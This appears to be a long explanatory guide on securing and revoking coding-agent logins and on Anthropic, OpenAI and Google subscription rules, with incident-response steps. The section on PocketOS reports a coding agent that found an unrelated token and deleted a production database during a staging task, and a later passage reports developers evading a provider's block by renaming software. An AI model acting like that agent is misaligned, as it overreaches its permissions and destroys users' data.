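People rarely publicize small losses, so these cases do not show what a typical theft costs. Where the method is known, the cases involve API keys or services that use them, not a coding agent's subscription token. The final cost can be much lower than the first bill. Google waived Davies's charge, and Anthropic refunded extra usage that it had linked to hijacked Claude accounts. But a refund depends on the provider, and Unit 42 says organizations have very little recourse to recover such charges.

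### How a domain token deleted a database

In April 2026, an AI coding agent destroyed the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies. No attacker was involved. The company's founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). PocketOS used Cursor's coding agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and hosted its data with Railway, which attackers broke into six months later.

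The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, so it searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete the volume that held the live database, which took nine seconds.

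Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms the main facts. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and sent a valid deletion request. Railway's website would have waited 48 hours before deleting the data, but the API the agent used deleted it at once.

Crane and Railway disagree about who was responsible for the token's broad access. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that he got no warning when he created this one. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that a project token could be limited further to a single environment. He conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and led users toward more access than they needed.

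Both accounts indicate that Crane's token could do far more than its job required. A token limited to staging would probably have saved the live database. But Crane may not have been able to make a safe token for changing the live service's domains. Abdelwahab lists no token limited to one kind of operation, so even a narrower one might have allowed the deletion.

Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume also deleted them. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

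Crane wrote his account before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. Railway recovered it a few days later, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface.

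The permanent loss was therefore smaller than the first reports suggested, though PocketOS's customers still had days of disruption. The spending formula is of little use for this kind of damage, because Ana could not revoke the token in time to stop a nine-second deletion, even if she were watching. How much she loses depends on whether the service can undo the deletion and whether she has a backup that the same token cannot reach.

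### Which credential could have bought the gifts?

It is sometimes unclear whether a loss came from the server. On April 17, 2026, someone used cyborghound's Claude account to buy three gift subscriptions in about two minutes. They cost $213.20, $106.60 and $21.32, for a total of $341.12, roughly the balance on the card. Three accounts that cyborghound did not recognize redeemed them immediately.

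Cyborghound says the stolen access could have come from the Claude Code login file on a rented Linux server, which cyborghound had deleted the day before, or from a browser session. Checking which one could have been used to make a purchase helps to show which was the source.

A browser session is the simpler explanation, because it gives access to the account's website, including the billing pages. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* reports that an attacker with a hijacked session can buy extra usage if the owner has saved a card. Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning* describes other cases of the same gift fraud and says that attackers sometimes get in through phishing or malware that captures logins.

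The evidence for the server's file is weaker. Anthropic's login documentation lists model requests, Remote Control and connectors as uses of that login, but not purchases. *Appendix G*, a third-party analysis of Claude Code's source code, lists two permissions that the program requests, one for using models and one for reading the user's profile. Neither sounds like permission to spend money. But the analysis is unofficial, and a service can fail to enforce a token's limits. No published test shows whether Anthropic's billing system would have accepted this login in April.

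Another clue points away from the server. Google flagged a suspicious Windows session in cyborghound's Google account that day, and cyborghound has never owned a Windows computer. A Claude login file should not let anyone into a Google account, so if the same thief was behind both, the thief probably had access to something besides that file.

The cause remains unconfirmed, as cyborghound also says. A stolen browser or Google session fits the evidence better, but nobody has shown how the thief obtained one. The case is therefore weak evidence that thieves can make purchases with a server's Claude Code login. The narrower one-year token is an even less likely route.

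Anthropic has since closed this route. As of October 2026, its *How to gift a Claude subscription* says that nobody can buy a gift subscription. A thief with a browser session and a saved card might still be able to buy extra usage.

### Code, saved conversations and the account itself

A thief who reaches the server can copy any source code the agent works on. For a company that sells software, the code may be worth more than the stolen model usage, and cancelling a credential does not remove the thief's copy. The code can also contain passwords or reveal weaknesses that help with a later attack.

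The agent's saved conversations are easy to forget. According to Anthropic (as of November 2026), each Claude Code configuration directory has its own settings, login and session history. On a Linux server, a thief who copies Ana's whole directory could therefore get both the login file and a record of her past work. That record may include private code, customer data from a bug report, or a database password that the agent printed while looking for a fault. Ana should count those secrets in the second step of her estimate even if she has deleted the files they came from.

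A thief can use a stolen account to commit other crimes. Kirk notes that this makes it much harder for investigators to trace the activity to its real source. To the provider, the requests appear to come from Ana, and she may have to explain traffic she did not send.

The provider may also suspend the account, either to protect the owner or because of what the thief did with it. Anthropic suspended De Swardt's account after agreeing that something was wrong with its usage, and Google suspended the idle prototype project. Suspension limits the loss, but it also stops the owner's legitimate work. If Ana's nightly jobs and daily coding all use one subscription, a suspension stops all of them.

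Getting help can take days. Davies waited several days to reach a human at Google. cyborghound was still waiting for an outcome from Anthropic eleven days after reporting the fraud.

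## How is access withdrawn, and does it work?

A stolen token works until the provider stops accepting it, even if the owner deletes their own copy. Deleting the copy is easy to confuse with the provider rejecting the token, because the agent on the owner's machine asks for a new login in both cases.

### Why a revoked token can keep working

A service can check each token against a central record on every request, so revocation takes effect at the next one. Alternatively, the token can contain the user's identity, permissions, an expiry time and a cryptographic signature that proves who issued it. The service then checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. This saves a lookup, but the service will still accept a revoked token until it expires.

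Suppose Ana's agent receives a signed access token at 9:50 that lasts one hour. A thief copies her login, and Ana revokes it at 10:00. The thief can no longer obtain new access tokens, but the 9:50 token may work until 10:50. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes short-lived access tokens as one way to limit this delay. It also notes that a revocation may not reach all of a provider's servers at the same moment.

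If a signed token lasted a year, it could keep working for up to a year after access was withdrawn, unless the provider checked it against a list of revoked tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI do not explain in their login documentation how they check the tokens their coding agents use.

### What the OAuth standards require

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009) describes how a program asks a provider to cancel a token. The program sends the token to a special address at the provider, which checks that the token was issued to that program and cancels it. Providers that follow the standard must support this for refresh tokens and should support it for access tokens. If a provider can cancel access tokens, cancelling a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens from the same login. When an access token is cancelled, the provider can choose whether to cancel the refresh token too. If it doesn't,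 the refresh token may still be usable to get a new access token.

The standard is of limited help after a theft. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed it to clean up tokens after a user logs out or uninstalls a program, and they state that it is not generally meant to counter token theft. The request must come from the program that received the token, so an owner who has already deleted the server depends on the provider to offer another way to revoke it, such as a page in the account settings. A success code also doesn't show that the request revoked a working token, because the provider returns the same code for a token that was already invalid.

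RFC 9700, a newer set of security recommendations from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, deals with theft more directly. For programs that cannot keep a secret, which generally include agents installed on users' machines, it requires providers either to tie the refresh token to a cryptographic key or to replace the token at every refresh. If the token is tied to a key, a thief who copies the token cannot use it without the key.

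Replacing the token can expose a theft. Suppose a thief copies refresh token R1 from Ana's server:

1. Ana's server refreshes first. The provider cancels R1 and issues R2.
2. The thief sends R1. The provider recognises it as a token it has already replaced, so two parties must hold the same login.
3. The provider cannot tell which of them is the thief, so it cancels R2 as well. Both lose access, and Ana logs in again.

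If the thief refreshes first, the provider detects the theft when Ana's server sends R1. This works only if both of them use the login. If Ana deletes her server after the thief has refreshed, nobody sends R1 again, and the thief can keep using the login undetected.

### Which actions stop a copied token?

| What Ana does | What it changes | Does a copied token stop working? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the credential file | One copy on one machine | No |
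| Deletes the server | Every copy on that machine | No |
| Logs out in the agent | The local copy, and sometimes the provider's record | Only if the program also revokes the token |
| Changes her password | How she signs in next time | Only if the provider cancels tokens when a password changes |
| Logs out of all devices on the website | Browser and app sessions | Not reliably, for a command-line agent |
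| Revokes the agent's token on the provider's website | The provider's record | Yes, after any delay |

The IETF recommendations allow providers to cancel refresh tokens after a password change or logout but do not require it. Changing a password therefore may not lock out a thief who holds a token.

The effect of logging out depends on the agent. As of November 2026, Anthropic documents that Claude Code's `/logout` command revokes the credential only for a Console sign-in that creates no API key. It does not say whether the command does so for an ordinary subscription login. *Appendix G*, the third-party analysis of Claude Code's source code, lists logout steps such as deleting stored credentials and clearing caches, but no request to Anthropic to cancel the token. The current version may behave differently.

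Codex's logout is also local, according to a June 2026 guide by Zakaria, a cloud architect. The command `codex logout` deletes the stored credential but does not disable an API key or end a ChatGPT session in the browser. Zakaria advises anyone whose `auth.json` may have leaked to revoke the credential separately.

Some companies combine several steps of withdrawing access in a single command or button. The logout command from Bird, a communications company, revokes the token at the provider and then deletes the local file that stores it. If the revocation fails, the command still deletes the file and displays a warning, so a user who misses the warning leaves a working token behind. Okta's *End All Sessions Function Revokes OAuth and OIDC Tokens* describes a button that ends all sessions and revokes unexpired refresh and access tokens.

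### The steps at each provider

Claude has separate controls for browser sessions and Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions?*, the "Log Out" button under Settings > Account immediately signs the user out of web browsers, mobile devices and desktop apps. Claude Code tokens are under Settings > Claude Code, where a trash-can icon removes each one. An owner whose server has been broken into needs to remove the tokens, and should also use the "Log Out" button in case the intruder has a browser session. To end a single unfamiliar session, the owner can use the list described in Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions* (as of January 2026), which shows each session's browser, approximate location and last use.

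Anthropic gives no separate instructions for revoking the one-year token. The owner approves it in the browser like an ordinary login, so it may appear in the Claude Code list, but Anthropic does not confirm this. Ana can check on the day she creates a token, so that she doesn't have to find out during a break-in.

OpenAI's session controls don't fully cover people who use Codex with a personal plan. As of about July 2026, OpenAI's *How do I log out of all of my devices?* directs ChatGPT users to Settings > Security > "Log out all", which can take up to 30 minutes to log out other devices. A separate button on the API Platform, OpenAI's site for developers, closes sessions there immediately. But OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* (about June 2026) lists Codex CLI sessions among those that the Active sessions page "does not show or manage".

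The list of active sessions covers OpenAI's own apps, so it can still contain an entry labelled "Codex". An owner might end that session and believe the server has lost access. OpenAI advises anyone who suspects unauthorized activity to change the password, review the sign-in methods and contact support, but it does not promise that these steps cancel a Codex login on a server.

Business customers who use Codex access tokens have a clearer way to withdraw access. The token's creator can revoke it on the Access tokens page, and a workspace owner or administrator can revoke anyone's, which is useful when a colleague leaves. OpenAI states (as of May 2026) that a revoked token cannot start new runs. Codex checks the token when a run starts, so a run already in progress may continue unless the owner stops it separately.

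Google users can remove Antigravity's access in their Google Account, under "Third-party apps & services". Cursor users can revoke a single device from a web dashboard. In the forum thread *Device Revocation Leaves Local Client Stuck in Auth Error*, a user complained that it was hard to sign in again on a machine they had revoked. The user also reported that the program on that machine could no longer send messages, which is evidence that the revocation worked.

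An API key has to be deleted or disabled in the developer account that issued it. Signing out of that account's website leaves the key working.

### Reports of tokens that survived a logout

The most specific report about Claude Code is issue 43801 in its public issue tracker. According to cyborghound, the issue describes tokens that remained valid after the user chose "Log out all sessions", even three to four days later and after a full restart of a virtual machine. The wait makes a short propagation delay an unlikely explanation, and the restart makes it unlikely that a running program had kept an old connection open.

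Cyborghound calls this a confirmed bug, but cites no reply from Anthropic and did not test the token from the deleted server. The result is also consistent with Anthropic's help page, which describes a separate button for removing Claude Code tokens. Cyborghound does not mention that button or indicate that the user who filed the issue tried it. The report is therefore good evidence that the general logout did not cover Claude Code in spring 2026, but it does not show that removing the token with that button fails. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since changed the general logout.

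Anthropic is able to cancel these tokens from its side. It did so when it suspended De Swardt's account.

Cyborghound instead recommends removing Anthropic's access in the Google account used to sign in, and calls this the only reliable way to cancel tokens. But it reports no test of this method, and Anthropic might still accept the Claude tokens afterward because it issued them itself. Aident AI's *Claude for Chrome Still Logged In After Logout?* warns that securing the Google account does not prove that Anthropic has cancelled a token it already issued.

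Aident AI, which sells tools for connecting agents to other services, wrote in August 2026 that users had reported Claude's Chrome extension staying signed in after a logout from all devices. They also reported that the extension's authorization might not appear in either the active sessions or the Claude Code list. The issue, number 82074, was still open at the time. For a server owner, the extension matters mainly on the laptop used to manage the server.

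The evidence from issue 34198 is weaker. SynapseAI's *OAuth tokens should be revoked server-side on claude logout*, an entry in an automated collection of error reports, lists it as a request for Claude Code to revoke tokens at Anthropic during logout and when a development container shuts down. The entry describes no test and no reply from Anthropic. The request suggests that the person who filed it found this feature missing, which fits the source code analysis, but it does not show how long a token remains valid.

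A user of Google's Antigravity noticed unusual quota usage, changed their password and removed the program's access. In *Unable to Remotely Sign Out All Antigravity Sessions*, they report that they then found no way to end all sessions remotely. They do not report that an old session kept working, and the thread contains no answer from Google. Removing the program's access may have been enough, but the user had no list of sessions to check.

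OpenAI's users have also asked for a list of active logins. *Add OAuth session management for OpenAI developer tools*, a 2026 forum post, imagines a developer who logs in to Codex on several servers and later learns that one has been compromised. The developer changes the password but cannot see which logins remain or revoke only the one on that server. The post does not report any test of whether a token still works after the password change. OpenAI had not replied by July 2026, but its page on active sessions confirms the post's main complaint.

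### Does a stolen Codex refresh token expire?

Eriksen claimed that a stolen Codex refresh token "doesn't expire", but he described no test and cited no document to support this. Hackread's *27,000-Download Codex UI Tool Secretly Stole OpenAI Refresh Tokens* (2026) reports that Aikido shared its findings about codexui-android on May 27, 2026.

OpenAI's documentation from the same month contradicts the claim. OpenAI tells users to log in again if a refresh token has expired, been revoked, or already been used on another machine. In November 2025, the OpenAI engineer Traut had described Codex repeatedly retrying refresh tokens that were expired, revoked or "exhausted" (already used), in *Improved token refresh handling to address "Re-connecting" behavior*. Traut changed Codex to treat these errors as permanent and ask the user to log in again.

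OpenAI also refuses used refresh tokens in practice. In a later change, *Fixed a hole in token refresh logic for app server*, Traut mentions continuing reports from users whose refresh token "was already used". Traut traced some of these reports to gaps in Codex's own refresh logic, so an owner who sees this message has reason to check for theft, but the message doesn't prove it.

A refresh token may not stop working immediately after it is used. To test the earlier change, Traut exhausted a refresh token by calling the refresh address more than 50 times in quick succession. Traut does not explain why it took so many calls. OpenAI may tolerate some reuse, perhaps so that two programs refreshing at the same moment do not lock each other out. If so, a thief might be able to use a copied token briefly after the owner's server has refreshed.

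Eriksen's claim is not true in general, but his concern about lasting access is partly justified. OpenAI publishes no maximum lifetime for a Codex login, and the IETF recommends expiring only refresh tokens that have gone unused for some time. The weekly job OpenAI suggests for keeping a login valid could also keep a thief's login valid.

OpenAI also does not document whether it cancels the newest token when an old one is reused, as RFC 9700 describes. If it does not cancel it, a thief who refreshes the token before Ana does could keep access even after she logs in again, because her new login would be separate from the stolen one. She should therefore ask OpenAI's support to cancel the old login.

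### How long leaked credentials last in practice

If nobody revokes a credential, its expiry date limits how long a thief can use it. According to Anthropic, a session on the Claude website lasts 28 days, but any activity restarts the 28 days. A thief who copies a session and reloads the page every few weeks might therefore keep it from expiring.

In Okta's batch of infostealer data, 29% of the Anthropic sessions had not expired when the batch was published. If the 28-day rule applied to all of them, their last recorded activity was less than 28 days before publication.

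API keys often have no expiry date. The thief who took METR's key used it for three weeks, until METR noticed. This is only one case, so it doesn't establish how long stolen keys typically remain usable, but it shows that a thief can have weeks to use a credential if the owner relies on it expiring.

### What to do after a break-in

The order of the steps matters because some destroy evidence and others lose their effect if the thief can undo them. Ana should work from a computer she has no reason to suspect, since malware on her laptop could steal each replacement credential as she creates it.

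1. **Stop the jobs.** Ana turns off the timers, chat triggers and CI workflows that start the agent, and stops any run in progress. She then uses her hosting company's firewall to cut the server off from the internet but does not delete it. This stops the thief from using the server, though not from using copied tokens elsewhere.

2. **Preserve the logs.** She takes a snapshot of the disk and saves the provider's usage records. She also takes screenshots of the active sessions, because OpenAI's list no longer shows a session after it ends. The snapshot contains live secrets, so she stores it as carefully as a password. This step should take minutes. Cyborghound discovered the gift purchases at 20:05 and collected evidence before starting to sign out sessions at 23:16, which left the thief about three more hours. If money is disappearing quickly, Ana should revoke first and save the records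 afterwards.

3. **Revoke the model credentials.** For Claude, she removes the Claude Code tokens and then logs out of all devices. She deletes any API keys and revokes any Codex access tokens. For a personal Codex login, she uses "Log out all", changes her password and asks OpenAI's support to cancel the Codex CLI sessions. In routine maintenance, OpenAI recommends creating and testing a replacement before revoking the old token, so that jobs keep running. After a theft, Ana should revoke first and accept the interruption.

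4. **Replace the work credentials.** She starts with those that can change code, delete data or move money, and cancels each old credential as well as creating a new one. She also looks for credentials she did not create, such as a new API key or an extra SSH key on her backup server, because replacing her own does not remove the thief's. The security company Corgea, in its advice on codexui-android, adds any secret that someone pasted into a Codex session on an affected machine.

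5. **Rebuild the server.** Ana installs a fresh system and does not copy the old home directory, which could contain a start-up hook or a malicious package. She restores the code from a repository after checking recent changes for anything she did not write. The new server gets its own login, created only after she has checked her laptop for malware.

6. **Check that the old token fails.** She sends one small request with the old token from a separate machine that holds no other credentials. Otherwise Claude Code might find an API key, use that, and make a dead token appear to work. The result she needs is an authentication error, because a message about a usage limit would mean that the provider still accepts the token.

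If a request succeeds soon after revocation, the revocation may not have taken effect yet, so Ana should repeat the test later that day. Codex's old access token might keep working until it expires, even if OpenAI has already cancelled the refresh token. If the old token still works after that, she should contact the provider's support with the times of her tests and the steps she took to revoke it. She should leave out the token itself, because anyone who could read the message could use it.

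## Do the providers' rules allow subscriptions to be used this way?

A provider can disable a login even if nobody has stolen it, if it decides that the owner is using it in a way its terms don't allow. As of November 2026, Anthropic lets Ana run Claude Code on her own server with her own plan. Different rules apply if the requests come from other people or if she uses another company's agent software. OpenAI and Google each set different limits.

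### One person's plan in the provider's own agent

Anthropic allows only its subscribers to use the subscription login and says it supports ordinary use of Claude Code and its other applications. The terms do not require a person at the keyboard, and Anthropic provides the non-interactive mode and the one-year token that unattended jobs rely on. A nightly job that repairs tests in Ana's own code is therefore within the rules.

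The rules are less clear about how much work such a job may do. Anthropic says the advertised limits of its individual plans assume "ordinary, individual usage" of Claude Code and the Agent SDK, its toolkit for building agents, but it does not define "ordinary" in hours or requests. An hour of work each night almost certainly qualifies. Round-the-clock use may not, since it led Anthropic to introduce its weekly limits.

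OpenAI is more cautious about unattended use of its own agent. As of May 2026, it recommends API keys, limits ChatGPT logins on CI runners to trusted private machines, and tells users not to run Codex with those logins for public or open-source repositories. OpenAI gives no reason, but strangers can submit text and code to a public repository, and the runner would hold somebody's personal login. If Ana wants Codex to handle bug reports from her public repository, she would need to use an API key to follow OpenAI's advice.

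### A plan that serves other people's requests

Suppose Ana's website has a chatbot that answers customers' questions by passing them to Claude Code on her plan. Anthropic forbids developers from routing requests through Free, Pro, Max or Ultra credentials on behalf of their users, and its terms make no exception for services that are free to use. So Ana would need an API key or an account with a cloud provider that offers Claude, such as Amazon Bedrock.

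Jobs that partly benefit other people are harder to classify. If a stranger reports a bug in Ana's project and her nightly job fixes it, Ana is still using Claude herself, and the fix goes into her code. But if her colleagues send the server their tasks by chat, they are using a plan that Anthropic priced for one person. Anthropic gives no example of either case, but "individual usage" fits the bug fix much better than the shared server.

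A company has more freedom with an API key. It may put its own key on a shared machine for its authorized staff, as long as it pays for the usage and does not resell it.

### A hosted service where each user signs in

Some companies rent out ready-made workspaces with a coding agent already installed. Anthropic allows them to include Claude Code if they accept its commercial terms and meet these conditions:

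- The company installs Claude Code as Anthropic published it and leaves every login method in place.
- Each user signs in with their own Claude plan, API key or cloud credential.
- Anthropic or the cloud provider bills each user directly, and the company does not pay for or resell the usage.

The company may not build a Claude login into its own application or collect its users' Claude credentials. A user may open a rented workspace, start the genuine Claude Code and sign in on Anthropic's page, but the company may not ask that user to paste a Claude token into a form on its own website.

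These provisions seem to be recent. Anthropic's Chinese version of the same legal page, from about May 2026, contains neither the section on hosted services nor the ban on collecting and storing credentials. Anthropic probably added both in the second half of the year, though the translation may have been out of date.

### A plan in a third-party harness

A third-party harness is agent software not made by the model's provider. The best known is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and instruct through messaging apps. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot and joined OpenAI in February 2026.

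A harness can use a Claude plan in two ways, and OpenClaw's setup guide for Claude, *Anthropic*, describes both (as of November 2026). OpenClaw can start the official Claude Code program on the same machine and give it tasks. Claude Code then sends the requests, and OpenClaw does not read or save Claude Code's login. Alternatively, the owner can paste a one-year Claude Code token into OpenClaw, which can then contact Anthropic directly. Those requests include a Claude Code version number because Anthropic checks the version before offering newer models.

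Anthropic's terms fit the route through Claude Code better, since Anthropic's own program still makes the requests. It's doubtful that they allow the direct route. The ban on storing Claude credentials clearly covers a company that gathers customers' tokens on its servers, but is less clear about an open-source program that saves Ana's token on her own machine. Even so, Anthropic says the login is meant for its own applications, so Ana has no firm permission to use it in someone else's.

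### How Anthropic's rules changed in 2026

In January, Claude logins suddenly stopped working in OpenCode, Clawdbot and other outside tools. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee said the API was the supported method for such tools. The block had also triggered some account bans, and the employee said Anthropic had lifted all the bans it knew about. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Anthropic Did Not Make a Mistake in Cutting Off Third-party Clients* argues that the block was justified because the terms had always prohibited using Claude Code's login on other platforms. Its author also sympathizes with the users, most of whom probably did not know their tools broke the terms.

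In February, Anthropic changed its documentation to say that using a plan's login "in any other product, tool, or service" violated its terms. *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*, from Engineer's Codex, recounts that many subscribers thought this also banned their personal scripts. Anthropic replied that it had only made existing wording consistent and would not cancel accounts. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, added that personal use and local experiments were fine, but that anyone building a business on the Agent SDK should use an API key.

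On Friday, April 3, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that Anthropic's plans would stop covering third-party harnesses, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). The change took effect at noon Pacific time the next day, starting with OpenClaw. Anthropic told subscribers in an email, which firloop posted on the discussion site Hacker News in *Tell HN*, that they could keep using these tools with their Claude login but would have to pay through extra usage. Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30% on prepaid usage, and a refund for anyone who wanted to leave.

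In May, Anthropic announced that paid plans would again cover outside tools, through a separate monthly credit, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports. From June 15, the credit would also have paid for the Agent SDK and `claude -p`, the command that runs Claude Code non-interactively. Zed, which makes a code editor, told its users to expect a credit of $20 a month on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans. It said users with extra usage turned on would pay API prices once the credit ran out. If Ana's nightly job costs $8 at API prices, a $100 credit would have covered 12 nights.

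The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused that credit plan just before it was due to start. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic feared losing customers during a price war with OpenAI and shortly before its stock market listing. This is plausible, but Anthropic said only that it wanted the plan to match actual usage better.

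In October, Anthropic introduced a new credit that is easy to confuse with the abandoned June credit. It pays for work done with an API key from a linked developer account. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 or $200 a month for Max subscribers and a shared balance of up to $500 for a team. Pro subscribers get nothing. The new credit is added to the plan, while the June credit would have replaced the plan's coverage of automated work. Anthropic confirmed on October 7 that `claude -p` and the Agent SDK still count against the plan's limits when the owner has signed in with a plan.

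This table shows what pays for an unattended job under the latest statements:

| How the job reaches Claude | What pays for it |
|---|---|
| `claude -p`, signed in with a plan | The plan's limits |
| `claude -p`, with an API key from the linked developer account | The monthly API credit, then any credit the owner has bought |
| OpenClaw running Claude Code, signed in with a plan | The plan's limits |
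| A harness that sends its own requests with a Claude login | Unclear: the plan's limits or extra usage |

The last row is unclear because the evidence conflicts. Anthropic's June notice said that "third-party app usage" still counted against the plan. But Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) describes signing in to Pi, another third-party harness, with a Claude plan in July. Pi warned that this use drew on extra usage, and Anthropic reportedly billed it that way. Anthropic may have meant only apps that work through the Agent SDK or Claude Code, but its notice does not define the term. Ana can find out by checking her usage page after one short run.

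### How OpenAI and Google treat outside harnesses

OpenAI responded to Anthropic's January block by welcoming the affected users. According to PiunikaWeb, OpenCode worked with OpenAI and quickly released a version that let people use their ChatGPT Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI also publicly supported the use of third-party tools.

A written rule was harder to find. In April, a developer on Hacker News who could find no official answer asked Steinberger, who posts there as steipete, whether a paid app could let its users use their Codex allowance. Another commenter replied that OpenAI employees had posted on X approving outside coding agents, but was not sure the company had said anything official. A subscriber who relies on those posts has less protection than one who relies on published terms, because OpenAI could change its position without revising a document.

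Google's terms for Antigravity prohibit third-party software from accessing the service and name using OpenClaw with an Antigravity login as an example. In 2026 Google suspended subscribers under this rule. Several describe their suspensions in the forum thread *Account Restricted Without WARNING*. One regained access after two weeks. Another spent about a week with Google's support staff, who asked for a screen recording of the failed login before they identified the cause.

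A notice in the thread then announced a "system-wide automated unban for all affected accounts". When a subscriber asked whether OpenClaw was now allowed, the reply was that Google still prohibited it. Anyone who reconnected OpenClaw afterwards therefore risked another suspension.

One user in the thread argued that the ban did not clearly cover Gemini CLI. Its code is open source, including the identifier it uses at sign-in, and the user compared OpenClaw to an independent email program that connects to Gmail. This comparison explains why people thought the practice was acceptable, but an open-source licence gives people rights over the program, not the service it connects to. The company running the service can still decide which programs may connect.

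### Why Anthropic restricts its plans, and why users object

Cherny defended the April change as a matter of capacity. "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools," he said, and added that Anthropic was prioritizing customers who used its own products and its API. A flat price works only if most subscribers use much less than the maximum. People sleep and take weekends off, but an agent such as OpenClaw can start using every five-hour allowance as soon as it opens.

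The gap between subscription and API prices is probably large, though the published figures are rough. The Next Web estimates that a day of continuous OpenClaw use would cost $1,000 to $5,000 at API prices, but it cites no source, and a plan's weekly limit would probably prevent anyone from sustaining that rate for long. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, describe subscriptions as heavily subsidized and estimate that they bring in only about 10% of Anthropic's revenue. They also argue that the subsidy can make commercial sense as a way to win customers.

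Critics reply that the limits already cap what each subscriber can use. In the discussion that firloop started, one commenter said that Claude Code's own scheduling features could use up a plan just as easily as OpenClaw. If so, Anthropic could have lowered the limits for everyone or charged more for continuous use, regardless of which program sent the requests. The abandoned June credit supports this criticism. It would have treated `claude -p` and third-party tools alike, which suggests that Anthropic also saw automated work as the main cost, whichever program it came from.

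Controlling abuse is a better reason for providers to care which program sends a request. A subscription login used in unfamiliar software may come from a harmless hobby project, a shared account or a stolen token. Unusual traffic is easier to spot if subscribers use only the official program. But the checks also catch honest customers, as the mistaken bans in January showed.

Steinberger's experience in April shows another weakness. He said Cherny had publicly allowed tools to work through Claude Code's command line, so he built OpenClaw to do that and turned off features that used a lot of the allowance. Anthropic still blocked parts of OpenClaw's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model. Steinberger called the result a "weird limbo". He said others got past the block by renaming a few things, which he refused to do. If he is right, the check stopped a developer who was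 trying to follow the rules but let through others who disguised their software.

Steinberger also accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its "closed harness" and then locking out open source. He had joined OpenAI less than two months earlier, so he was criticizing his employer's competitor. But people without that interest make a similar complaint. Invidious Musings favors OpenCode's interface but says the plan's lower price is available only through Anthropic's software. Anthropic also uses its terms against direct rivals. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic stopped the AI company xAI from using Claude through Cursor, and notes that Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product.

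The short notice is harder to defend than the price. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) quotes Steinberger as saying that he and the investor Dave Morin tried to talk Anthropic out of the change but only delayed it by a week. Anthropic had therefore decided on it well before telling subscribers, who got less than a day to adapt. The refund and credit reduced their loss but did not give them time to rebuild their jobs.

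Vague rules put most of the risk on careful users. Some people defend them because they think users would exploit any precise limit. One commenter who replied to Steinberger compared agents on a flat plan to people with a taxi subscription who schedule rides with nobody in the car. Such exploitation is a real problem, but Anthropic could publish a few examples of acceptable unattended jobs without revealing how it detects abuse.

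### Do the rules make credentials safer?

The ban on collecting Claude credentials improves security because an attacker who breaks into a service that complies will find fewer logins to steal. Since every sign-in has to go through Anthropic's own page, users can also tell that a service asking for a Claude password or token on its own page is either breaking the rules or trying to steal their credentials.

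The ban leaves a large gap because it covers Claude logins and session tokens but not API keys. Services are still allowed to store API keys that customers give them, and attackers may have taken such keys from OpenCode Console. Pushing people from subscriptions to API keys could even increase the number of keys that services store.

The providers' rules govern how users sign in on hosted platforms, but they cannot keep the login out of the host's reach. Once a user has signed in to Claude Code in a rented workspace, the login is normally stored in a file on the hosting company's machine. The company has promised not to collect it, but its administrators can usually read the disk. An intruder who gains their access can too, so the user has to trust the company's security as well as its conduct.

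A rule against storing logins would not have deterred the makers of codexui-android, since criminals ignore the terms. Such a rule helps mainly after someone discovers the theft, when it gives the provider clear grounds to block the software.

Restrictions can also weaken security if they lead people to disguise their tools. A harness that imitates Claude Code's traffic to avoid a block makes it harder for Anthropic to notice a thief who does the same.

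The October credit may improve an individual owner's security more than the bans do. Ana can claim it without adding a payment card to the linked developer account, and create an API key there for her nightly job. If she has bought no other credit and left automatic top-ups off, API requests stop when the monthly credit runs out, so a thief who copied the key could spend at most what remained of her $100. Her nightly job would also stop when the credit ran out, but her plan would still cover her daily work.

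### When the provider cuts off a job

Someone working at a keyboard notices a suspension at once and can switch to another tool, but an unattended job might fail for days before anyone finds out. If the Google subscriber who waited two weeks had been running a nightly job, it would have missed about 14 runs. That hardly matters if the job writes summaries, but if it installs security updates, the server could spend two weeks with known flaws.

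The owner may not know that the job breaks a rule. One person in the Google thread reported that OpenClaw had silently fallen back to an Antigravity login, and that they noticed only after several conversations. Another believed that Google had suspended them for using VS Code extensions that tracked their remaining quota. On a server with automatic updates, a new version of a harness could change how it signs in, and the owner might not find out until the provider suspends the account.

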